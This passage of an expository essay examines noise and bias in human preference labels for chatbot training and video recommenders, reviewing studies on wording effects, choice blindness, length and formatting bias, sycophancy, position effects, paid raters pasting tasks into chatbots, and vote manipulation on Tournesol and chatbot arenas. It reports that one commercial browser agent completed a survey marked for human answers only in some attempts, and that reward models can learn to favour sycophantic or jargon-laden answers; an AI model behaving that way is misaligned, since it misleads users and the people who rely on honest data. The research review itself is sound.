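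The wording experiment changed only the question. When "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", people chose the path with more points so far about 10 percentage points more often. Changing it to "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no clear difference, perhaps because about 70% of choices in the control group already matched that standard. Each group had only nine people, and the statistical tests treat their roughly 430 choices as independent, so the 10-point shift is less certain than the tests suggest.

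New wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the van ended up as well as its points. The wording had no significant effect of that kind, but it did make people's choices depend more on the quality of decisions.

These experiments compare different groups, so they can only suggest why one person's answers might change. A rater who reads "prefer" one way for some pairs and another way for others will look noisy, even if each choice is right under the reading used. A Tournesol contributor deciding which video "should be largely recommended" could likewise judge by their own enjoyment one evening and by the public's interest the next. Because Tournesol keeps only the latest answer for each pair, the change would not be visible in its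 scores.

### Preferences formed on the spot

Even when a question is clear, the rater may not have a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on two older lines of research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that some people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random answers, as if they had no stable opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others showed that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. Their answer can therefore depend on how they are asked. For example, people sometimes choose A over B directly but rate B higher on a scale.

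If someone chooses A over B 75% of the time because they weigh real considerations differently each time, the Bradley–Terry model can treat this as a weak preference for A, but if they have no view, there is no preference for the model to learn.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of their 44 PRISM cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. The greeting with scores from 10 to 100 was among the non-attitudes. In one of the constructed preferences, a person scored a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Ghafouri and colleagues report that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude. This is partly circular, because their definition of a non-attitude requires content that gives people no plausible basis for a preference.

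In the PluriHarms dataset, people rate how harmful a request to a chatbot is, from 0 to 100. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to a request for help maximising its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. The second request is just as dangerous but sounds more like ordinary engineering. The 16.7% figure comes from only three pairs of requests, and readers might see small differences in meaning within a pair.

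The more consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistent ratings tend to be lenient. The gap could also be an artefact of the scale, since someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

### Swapping the answer after the choice

Choice blindness is a failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with the option you rejected. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces, and most accepted the photograph they had rejected as their own choice. Wu tested whether choice blindness also occurs in preference labelling.

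Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a site for hiring study participants. Each saw 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, with the two answers side by side, and picked the better one in each pair. After ten of these choices, a new page showed a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written reason. On four of those ten pages, the answer was the one the participant had rejected. The page showed neither the other answer nor the labels A and B, so participants had to rely on memory.

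Participants missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. AI models sorted the written reasons by what the reasons drew on, and the sorting was checked by hand.

| What the written reason drew on | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The answer the participant had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The rejected answer on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |
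| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% |

In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star", and the participant chose an answer about the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this rejected answer as specific and accurate.

People can miss a swap even if they chose for a good reason, so the missed swaps don't show that the original choices were close to random. Participants may forget which of two short answers they picked and assume the page is correct. In 69 cases the reason matched the answer the participant had really chosen, so they evidently remembered something about it. Participants also agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels 56.1% of the time. Random choices would agree about 50% of the time, and with 1,000 choices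 the difference is unlikely to be luck. A direct test would be to have people choose again later, which Wu leaves to future work.

Some participants may have noticed the swap and said nothing. In a questionnaire at the end, 40% showed some awareness of it, including nine people who described the trick but had never objected. The questionnaire may also have prompted suspicions that participants didn't have at the time.

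The swap also came after the participant had clicked. Ordinary labelling software stores the click and moves on, so the study doesn't show that labels in real datasets are wrong. (Wu tested the effect of wrong labels separately, by flipping existing ones in a simulation.)

The experiment is better evidence that a convincing written reason may not explain the choice, because in 42 cases people defended an answer they had rejected. It also suggests that raters would often miss a software fault that recorded the wrong answer, even if they saw that answer on a review page.

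### Long items and long campaigns

Long items give raters more to forget and more reason to skim. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators judged 60 pairs of stories, each about 500 words long, on six qualities. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. Reading both stories in 108 seconds takes more than 550 words a minute, over twice a typical reading speed, and leaves no time for the ratings. At 418 seconds a pair, the whole task takes about seven hours. The researchers kept the data from one very fast annotator, a professional reader, partly because the pace was steady. The steady pace makes it unlikely that the annotator started rushing late in the task, but they could have skimmed from the start.

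Difficulty may matter as much as length. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that even qualified evaluators were often inconsistent when comparing complex, high-quality answers. But the researchers had different people judge each pair in its two presentation orders, so the result doesn't separate inconsistency within one person from disagreement between people.

Some of the most detailed evidence on time spent labelling comes from outside preference data. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Over seven batches, agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.60 on a version of kappa that assumes random raters would use every label equally often. The average run of identical labels also rose, from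 about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9.

Fatigue may explain this, but the evidence is mixed. The students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement stayed stable, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off. Tweet length made almost no difference. The longer runs don't prove that the students had stopped thinking either. Randomly ordered labels in the dataset's overall proportions would form runs of about 1.6 labels on average, so a change in the mix of tweets could explain the longer runs.

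The best predictor of agreement was how close in time the students worked. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that university deadlines made the students spread their work over more days in later batches. But students who labelled so many of the same tweets within a minute of each other were probably working side by side. The software hid their labels from each other, but they could still have talked. The study also measures agreement between people, so it can't show whether any one student became less consistent.

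Mental effort may matter within a single session too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people in one game and tested them in another. Those who had learned the harder standard, the quality of decisions, rated their difficulty focusing at 2.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.2 for those who had learned to count points. This could explain why the training failed to carry over, but each group had only ten people and the ratings were self-reported.

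### Shared working conditions

If tiredness makes raters choose more randomly, the errors average out over many labels. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that working conditions could instead push many raters in the same direction, since raters at one company may share schedules, low pay and exposure to distressing material. They suggest that raters under lasting strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation over answers that turn sooner to practical advice.

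The paper hypothesizes that strain on raters affects their preference labels and proposes an audit, but it reports no measured effect on those labels. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material. We don't know whether preference raters work under similar conditions or whether such conditions change their choices.

The paper uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect. Suppose raters under strain produce 20% of the labels, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. The share of labels favoring that answer then rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points. For an evenly matched pair, it rises from 50% to 53%, which a reward model would learn as a score gap of 0.12.

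Shared conditions would also make a dataset less informative than one of the same size with independent labels. If a company collects one label from each of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, an estimate from those labels is only as precise as one from about 48 independent raters. This correlation makes any bias harder to measure, but the average shift would still be 3 points if every rater's errors were independent.

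The most direct prediction is that raters will increasingly favour validating answers as they see more distressing material. Testing this requires private records from labelling companies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also plan a pilot that outsiders could run, which would give 200 prompts to three versions of Tülu 3, an open chatbot model, and measure how comforting the replies are. The pilot would test only whether the measurements work. It couldn't show much about human raters, because another AI model, GPT-4o, supplied preference ratings for Tülu 3's training. For a causal test, they suggest comparing raters under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review because it could harm the raters.

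## Features of the items and the screen that pull judgements one way

Many raters may lean in the same direction because they share working conditions, or because of the items themselves and the screen that displays them. A long answer looks thorough and a confident one sounds correct. One of the two answers also has to appear first, which can affect the choice.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that winning answers averaged 192 words and losing answers 160 in about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between answers from two AI models. This difference doesn't show that voters prefer length for its own sake, because better models may write more and the extra words may be useful. To isolate the effect of length or any other feature, researchers need pairs that differ only in that feature.

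### Pairs that differ in one feature

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs of answers meant to differ in only one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. GPT-4o answered a question, then rewrote its answer to strengthen one feature, for instance by making it longer and changing nothing else. It then rewrote that version to remove the feature. Raters compared the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

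In one illustration, the plain answer says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure, and the jargon version says that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

Three crowdworkers judged each of 100 pairs for length, lists, jargon and agreement, and the majority decided. Four reward models judged the same pairs.

| Feature strengthened | Human majorities choosing it | Reward models choosing it |
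|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| List formatting | About 90% | 89.5% |
| Agreement with the user | About 50% | Slightly less |

People usually rejected padding and jargon, but majority votes make individual preferences look stronger than they were. If each person picks the shorter version 61% of the time, a majority of three will pick it 66% of the time. Raters also agreed very little about length. Their agreement was 71.9% on a measure that counts a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one split as two-thirds. Random answers would score about 71% if people called a tie a third of the time, and 75% if they never did. The result is decent evidence that people mildly dislike padding on average, but not that they dislike it strongly.

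Across all five features, the reward models conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was about 15% for lists and over 50% for jargon and vagueness. For jargon, two judges choosing independently at the preference rates in the table would conflict on 48.5% of pairs, so the models did no better than chance at predicting which technical answers people would like. Some of the conflict must come from noise in the human majorities, because each is based on only three votes.

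The vagueness result warrants more caution because three of the paper's authors judged those pairs, and they knew what the experiment was about. They served as judges because the questions were about language processing research.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also checked 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, it won 65.5% of the time. They describe these as human choices, although the collection also contains labels from AI models. Jargon may do better here than in the rewritten pairs because technical language often accompanies expertise. A reward model trained on such labels can learn to reward the jargon itself, and training can make this bias stronger than it was in the labels.

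### Length

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary practice than padded answers. An AI model wrote legal documents at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate), and practising lawyers compared them. The lawyers chose the higher-quality document 66.9% of the time, but that document was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so they might have been responding to its quality or its length.

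Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. Each excellent document stayed the same, but the AI model wrote a new version of the weaker one at the same nominal quality. The weaker document was now longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter before. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Yang and colleagues split the original advantage with a simple model. If Q is the effect of quality and L the effect of being longer, then

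win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

Subtracting one from the other gives L = 13.3 percentage points, which leaves Q = 7.0. Length would then account for about two-thirds of the excellent document's original 20.3-point advantage. This estimate is rough because there were only twelve lawyers, and the share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 94%.

The test also changed more than length. An excellent document was typically twice as long as an intermediate one, so the replacement had to be about three times as long as the original. A model with that much space may cover points it had left out. Yang and colleagues accept that the lawyers may have been rewarding useful analysis.

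The lawyers may have used length partly as a quick cue, noticing which document was longer without paying much attention to how much longer it was. In the original comparisons, they chose the better document 64.0% of the time when the gap in length was smallest and 65.7% of the time when it was largest.

The medium also affects how much length raises ratings. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had some people read pairs of chatbot answers and others listen to the same words. Both groups rated longer answers higher, but the same increase in length added 4.9 points on a 100-point scale for readers and 3.5 for listeners. Extra information can't explain the difference because the words were identical. Listeners may have been less patient, since they had to hear each answer to the end. The difference was only just statistically significant, so the true difference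 could be much smaller.

The bias towards longer answers is weaker in some datasets than in others. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%, compared with 20% in the Arena votes.

### Lists, bold type and exclamation marks

Of the features that Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated, list formatting had by far the largest effect on people. Lists let a rater see the main points without reading every sentence. This may be a real benefit to the reader, or it may make thin content look organised, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. (The instruction printed in the paper for removing list formatting is actually the one for removing flattery, presumably by mistake.)

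Zhang and colleagues found that winning answers in the Arena votes also used more bold type, lists and exclamation marks. Exclamation marks appeared in 18.5% of winning answers and 15.8% of losing ones. These simple counts have the same weakness as the word counts.

Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of formatting by taking answers that contained a feature, such as bold type, and removing only that feature. They tested 200 pairs for each feature, but only on AI models. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 75.8% of the time. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but Arena voters did not, so GPT-4's preferences are a poor guide to what people like.

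### Confident tone

A rater who can't easily check a fact may rely on how confidently an answer states it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by instructing AI models to sound either authoritative or cautious and unsure. Crowdworkers saw the answers but not the instructions, and marked any factual errors.

Instructions like these can change an answer's content as well as its tone. To allow for this, Hosking and colleagues carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more.

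A separate group of crowdworkers scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and their scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed and 0.53 with how complex the language was. These correlations can't show whether assertive or complex language raised the scores, because good answers may also deserve to sound confident. The comparison with checked errors is stronger evidence, although the researchers who had proposed the effect did the checking.

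Complex language did not mislead crowdworkers in the same way. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in the more complex answers, but crowdworkers reported about the same number regardless of complexity. This fits the later finding that people mostly reject jargon when nothing else changes.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in the HH-RLHF dataset. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, then used a statistical model to predict from these features which reply raters preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters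 also favoured truthful replies.

Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, chose between a reply that explained the mistake and a persuasive one that agreed with it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The test was severe because a reward model had picked each agreeing reply as the best of 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers were judging replies to somebody else's belief, so the test measured whether they could be deceived, not whether they could be flattered.

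More recently, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to score how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They report how often the preferred answer was more, equally or less agreeable than the rejected one. The three datasets are easier to compare without the equal cases.

| Dataset | Winner more agreeable | Winner less agreeable | Share won by the more agreeable answer, leaving out equal cases |
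|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Much of this lean towards agreeable answers is harmless because it occurs when the user is right. It is worrying when the user is wrong, and the datasets differ in those cases. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries, the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won.

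Part of the difference may come from who is judging. Arena voters judge replies to their own messages, so when the chatbot agrees with the user, it is agreeing with the voter. HH-RLHF crowdworkers were asked to judge as if they had written the requests. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used outside raters, which may be why they found no overall preference for agreement.

Studies of people using chatbots themselves find a preference for sycophancy. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their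 chosen chatbot understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Labels based on which chatbot users would rather keep talking to may therefore be a poor measure of useful advice.

People do not always prefer more flattery, however. Participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) preferred newer models to older ones, but not because the newer models were more sycophantic. The results are consistent with developers having already set sycophancy near the level users like.

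### First or second, left or right

Position effects are easier to isolate because researchers can swap two items without changing either. Much of the evidence concerns language models that compare answers in place of people. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four such models compared each pair of summaries in both orders and could not declare a tie. Swapping the order changed the preferred summary in 24% of pairs for the most consistent model and 53% for the least consistent.

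These figures mix bias with noise, because a judge that chose at random would also change its verdict in half of all pairs. Repeating the comparison in the same order helps separate them. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of video editing, used a language-model judge that gave the same verdict 83% to 87% of the time when the order stayed the same. When the order changed, its verdicts shifted heavily towards whichever edit appeared as Video A. More runs in the same order would only have reproduced this bias.

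People seem to show smaller effects, and not always in the same direction. In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, 94 participants read or heard two answers in an order that varied between participants. They rated the second answer about 2.6 points higher on the 100-point scale, perhaps because they remembered it better. When participants named a winner, their ratings of the two answers typically differed by 34 points if they had read the answers and by 20 if they had heard them. A 2.6-point shift would therefore change the winner only in close pairs. The 500 people who tried three chatbots showed no tendency to choose the one they had tried first.

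Both results concern the order in which people see items. People who see two items side by side can look back and forth, so left-right position could have a different effect.

The usual precaution is to randomise the order. Suppose that appearing on the left adds 0.5 to an item's perceived score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A and B are equally good and A is always on the left, A will win 62% of the time. With random positions, each item is on the left equally often, so A wins 50%. If A is better by 1 point, it should win 73% of the time, but it would win 82% if always on the left and 72% with random positions.

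Randomising positions therefore turns a position bias into noise, but it also makes real differences look slightly smaller. It doesn't correct any individual label. If only one person sees a pair, that person's choice is still biased towards one side, and these biases cancel only across many pairs.

### Voting for the funnier video

YouTube Slam was an experiment that ran for a few months in 2011 and 2012. Its comedy section showed people two videos, placed left and right at random, and asked which was funnier. *YouTube Comedy Slam Preference Data* (Shetty, 2012) contains about 1.7 million of these votes and is one of the largest public collections of choices between videos. Each line gives the left video, the right video and the side that won.

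It is easy to check for a position effect in this file. The videos were randomly assigned to the left or right, so the left side should win half of the votes if position doesn't matter. With 1.7 million independent votes, chance would typically move that share by only 0.04 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger because some people voted many times, and the file doesn't identify voters.

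Randomizing the videos' positions could not prevent YouTube Slam's scoring rules from influencing votes. YouTube (2011) invited people to "earn points for predicting the crowd favorites". Voters received two points for choosing the video that was more popular with other users, according to Digital Trends' *Google launches YouTube Slam to encourage video discovery*. *Gamification for Improved Search Ranking for YouTube Topics* (DuHadway and Shetty, 2012) describes a weekly leaderboard for the users who were best at predicting the more popular video.

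Suppose a voter finds video B funnier but thinks there is a 60% chance that most people prefer A. Voting for A earns 1.2 points on average and voting for B earns 0.8. A voter who wants points should therefore vote for A, even though the task is to pick the funnier video. Many voters may have ignored the points, and a guess about what most people prefer often matches the voter's own taste. But if most voters guess and share a mistaken idea of what is popular, that mistake biases the labels.

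### Familiar creators, displayed scores and halo effects

Signs of popularity could have a similar effect even without a points system. A rater can see from a view count what other people watched, and can guess from a well-known creator's name what they will like. A rater who has enjoyed twenty videos from one channel may also judge the next one more kindly than someone new to the channel would.

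To test for this effect, researchers could show the same video to similar people under different channel names, or with and without its view count. This is easier with a narrated animation than with a presenter whose face and voice are familiar. Comparing a channel's followers with other viewers would not isolate the effect, because followers may rate the channel highly after knowing it well and finding it reliable.

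A displayed score can also act as an anchor, shifting later judgements towards it. In laboratory experiments published in 2013, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues showed television viewers an artificial programme rating, supposedly from a recommender, and asked for their own ratings. The viewers' ratings moved towards the displayed one. In further tests, the shift was roughly proportional to how far the researchers had moved the displayed rating.

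Pairwise comparisons have the same problem if the two items display different scores. Suppose a viewer would give two videos 3.5 stars each, but the screen shows 4.5 for one and 2.5 for the other. If each judgement moves a fifth of the way towards the displayed score, the viewer will value them at 3.7 and 3.3 and probably choose the first. Hiding the scores until after the vote would help only if the viewer has not already seen them. Tournesol contributors who find a video through the platform's recommendations already know that it scored well.

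Judgements on separate criteria can also affect each other. In a halo effect, an overall impression affects ratings of qualities that have little to do with it. Hosking and colleagues found one when they paired some questions with answers a model had written to different questions. Crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them, even though an answer to the wrong question can still be true and consistent.

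The same could happen with Tournesol's optional criteria. Someone who finds a lecture charming might also move the slider for "reliable and not misleading" towards that lecture. A high correlation between enjoyment and reliability ratings would not prove this, since careful creators may also be good presenters. Researchers could test it by re-editing a lecture to make it livelier without changing its claims, then checking whether its reliability score rises.

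### Is a preference for longer answers an error?

Raters who favour longer answers may be mistaking length for quality, or they may want the extra material, and the votes alone don't show which.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length matters mainly because longer answers carry more information. They asked GPT-4 to compare ordinary answers with altered ones. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. But an answer pasted three times lost to the single copy, and answers full of loosely related detail also lost, although a preference for length itself should have made both win. Because the judge was an AI model, the experiment provides little direct evidence about people.

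Human studies don't settle whether length itself sways judgements. Crowdworkers mildly preferred the shorter answer when the extra words added nothing, which suggests that people don't value length for its own sake. Lawyers shifted towards the weaker document when it became the longer one, which could mean that length misled them or that the longer document was more useful.

Both explanations may be partly right. Raters may want information and use length as a quick sign of it. This would work when long answers are informative but mislead raters when the answers are padded, especially if they skim. The crowdworkers who rejected padding had to write a detailed reason for each choice, so they may have read more carefully than most people who vote on chatbot answers.

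A better experiment would vary length and information separately, and ask some raters to judge quickly and others only after answering questions about both texts. The three explanations predict different results:

| What raters are doing | Padded answer, quick judgement | Padded answer, careful reading | Longer answer with useful additions, careful reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using length as a shortcut | Wins | Loses | Wins |
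| Seeking information | Loses | Loses | Wins |
| Enjoying length itself | Wins | Wins | Wins |

If raters preferred padded answers only when they judged quickly, the preference would be an error by their own standards. If they still preferred padded answers when they knew the padding added nothing, the preference would be a taste, but it would still bias labels meant to measure accuracy.

For the legal documents, a direct check would be to ask the lawyers which passages of the longer version they would keep in a copy for a client. If they cut most of the added text, they probably overvalued it when they made their choice.

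## Who gives the judgements and which pairs they compare

A practising lawyer, a crowdworker and someone trying out a chatbot for fun judge the same two answers with different knowledge and different reasons to choose carefully. They also tend to see different pairs, because employers assign pairs to paid raters while volunteers often pick their own.

| | Paid crowdworkers | Tournesol volunteers | Visitors to a public chatbot comparison site |
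|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Through a hiring platform or labelling company | They sign up | They open the site, sometimes without an account |
| Main motive | Pay | Better recommendations | Free chatbots, curiosity or a class exercise |
| Expertise | Whatever the employer screens for | Mixed, and contributors can declare it | Usually unknown |
| Usual checks | Approval ratings and test questions | Trusted email addresses and vouching | Hidden model names |
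| Who picks the items | The employer | The contributor | The visitor writes the prompt and the site picks the models |
| Typical failure | Rushing, or handing the task to a chatbot | A narrow group supplies most of the data | Unusual prompts and partisan votes |

### Paid raters and their chatbots

A developer who pays raters can choose whom to hire, but raters paid by the task earn more by finishing sooner. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on US data workers, lists low wages, time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics among their problems.

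Raters in a hurry used to produce mostly careless clicks, which are largely noise. Now they can paste the task into a chatbot. Because chatbots share many preferences, their labels add bias. Suppose people split evenly between a plain answer and one with bold type, while chatbots always pick the bold one. The bold answer wins 54% of the time if chatbots supply 8% of the labels, and 70% if they supply 40%.

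In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) measured how often paid survey takers use language models. In July and August 2025, they gave a five-minute survey about drones and privacy to about 50 people on each of two hiring platforms and recorded what people copied and pasted. They flagged people who both copied survey text and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, people who pasted at least once for every open question, and people who admitted using AI.

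On Prolific, 8% of participants were flagged, compared with 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. Everyone in both groups had an approval rating above 98%, so this common filter was little help. The Prolific figure represents only four people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were working together.

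Simple countermeasures against AI use had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked another 50 people on Prolific to agree not to use AI and flagged none of them, but the fall from four people to none could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting, yet at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use a language model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

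AI agents that operate a web browser can fill in a survey without the person's help. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin gave their survey to three commercial agents to complete. Gemini refused in all 90 attempts. When the survey included a request for human answers only, Claude refused in all 30 attempts, but Perplexity finished in 7 of 30. The instructions to the agents were short and simple, so someone determined to cheat might succeed more often.

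*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6% to 41% of respondents on seven platforms failed tests designed to catch AI agents, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If the tests catch every agent and human respondents fail as often online as in person, agents made up roughly 4% to 40% of respondents. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary on this kind of research, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out that the people using the agents are only trying to earn a few dollars and have no particular answer to promote, but their agents' shared response patterns can still bias the results.

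Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had paid crowd workers to write free-text answers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written by language models. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so less experienced researchers may be missing cases. Six of the 44 kept the suspect answers without marking them.

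These figures all come from surveys, and most concern written answers. A preference label may be a single click, which is quicker to give honestly than a written answer but leaves no text to inspect for AI use. The problem also occurs among professional labellers. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that multiple contractors who help improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. These dismissals don't establish how common the practice is.

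*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect raters who copy a chatbot's answers, using only the choices they submit. The developer has a chatbot label the same pairs and keeps only those where it chose, for example, the answer on the left. Careful raters will sometimes choose the answer on the right, often on the same pairs as each other. Two careful raters' choices therefore match more often when compared on the same pair than when compared on two different pairs. A rater who copied the chatbot chose left every time, so their choices match a careful rater's equally often in both comparisons. The rater's score is the difference between the two match rates, which is about zero for someone who copies.

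The method did well on mixed crowds when the researchers added simulated cheats to real labels. But it can't reliably catch a rater who forms an opinion and then blends it with the chatbot's. An honest rater who agreed with the chatbot on every pair would also score zero.

### Volunteers select themselves

Volunteers have less reason to delegate the work, since they can choose not to do it. The main concern is that they may not be representative. In 2021, Hoang and colleagues expected, but had not measured, an overrepresentation of young, technically minded men on Tournesol, as in many online projects. They were considering giving extra voting weight to people from underrepresented groups. Such weights can correct the balance of age and sex, but the few older women who join may still differ from those who don't.

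Hoang and colleagues found that contributions followed a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a handful of people made most of the comparisons and the majority made very few. By August 2023 the average was about 20 comparisons per contributor, but in such a distribution the typical contributor makes far fewer. If, for example, the second most active of 7,000 contributors made half as many comparisons as the first, the third made a third as many as the first, and so on, the top 1% would supply about half of the data.

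Tournesol limits how much an active contributor can influence any one video's score. In the 2021 scoring model, a contributor reached half of their maximum influence on a video after three comparisons involving it, and three-quarters after nine. Active contributors still affect more videos. In the later system that Hoang and colleagues describe, the 100 trusted contributors who have compared the most videos also set the common scale to which the software fits everyone else's scores.

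Differences in slider habits, such as staying near the middle or using the ends, can look like differences of opinion. Under Tournesol's current scoring model, someone who moves the slider about twice as far as a more cautious contributor can produce score gaps three times as large, even if their opinions are identical. Rescaling the two contributors' scores against each other reduces the difference. But if the cautious contributor found the videos nearly equal, rescaling exaggerates a weak preference.

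Tournesol's contributors mostly compare videos they think well of, so it has plenty of evidence for ranking good videos but little about bad ones. A misleading video that no contributor compares gets no score, however many people watch it.

### Votes with a purpose

A volunteer may care about the result more than about answering the question. Someone who wants a video to do well can drag the slider all the way towards it, whatever they think of the alternative.

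Using a median instead of an average makes this tactic less effective. If five contributors would honestly score a video 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the last one inflates their score to 60, the average jumps from 4 to 14.8 but the median stays at 4. However, someone whose honest score is below the median can still raise the median by exaggerating. Hoang and colleagues also acknowledge that the mathematical guarantee behind their 2021 design doesn't quite cover pairwise comparisons.

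Fake accounts are a more serious threat, since one person with enough of them can move a median. Tournesol gives more weight to people vouched for by other contributors and to people with email addresses from organisations it trusts not to create fake accounts, such as universities. Suppose ten people with trusted addresses and no vouches publicly compare a video. Each has 0.8 of a vote, for a total of 8. If 100 unverified accounts also compare it, Tournesol limits them to 2 votes plus a tenth of the trusted total, which gives them 2.8 votes between them, or about a quarter of the voting weight.

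This security has a drawback, because people with a university email address get more say than equally honest people with a Gmail account. If highly educated people are already overrepresented among the volunteers, the rule probably increases that imbalance.

On a public chatbot arena, visitors vote between answers from unnamed models, so a voter who wants to help one model must first work out which answer it wrote. They can ask the chatbots who made them or look for a familiar style. Suppose two models have 500 wins each against each other, and supporters of one add 50 votes. That model now wins 52.4% of the time, a score gap of about 0.1. This can change the order of models that are close together, though it would hardly matter if one were far better.

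Uneven sampling can produce a gap of the same size even when every vote is honest. If a developer enters ten equally good versions of a model, collects 1,000 votes on each against evenly matched opponents, and publishes only the highest score, chance alone will typically put that score about 0.1 above the true one. An arena can also show some models far more often than others, which makes their scores more precise and gives their developers more votes to learn from.

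### A public arena in France

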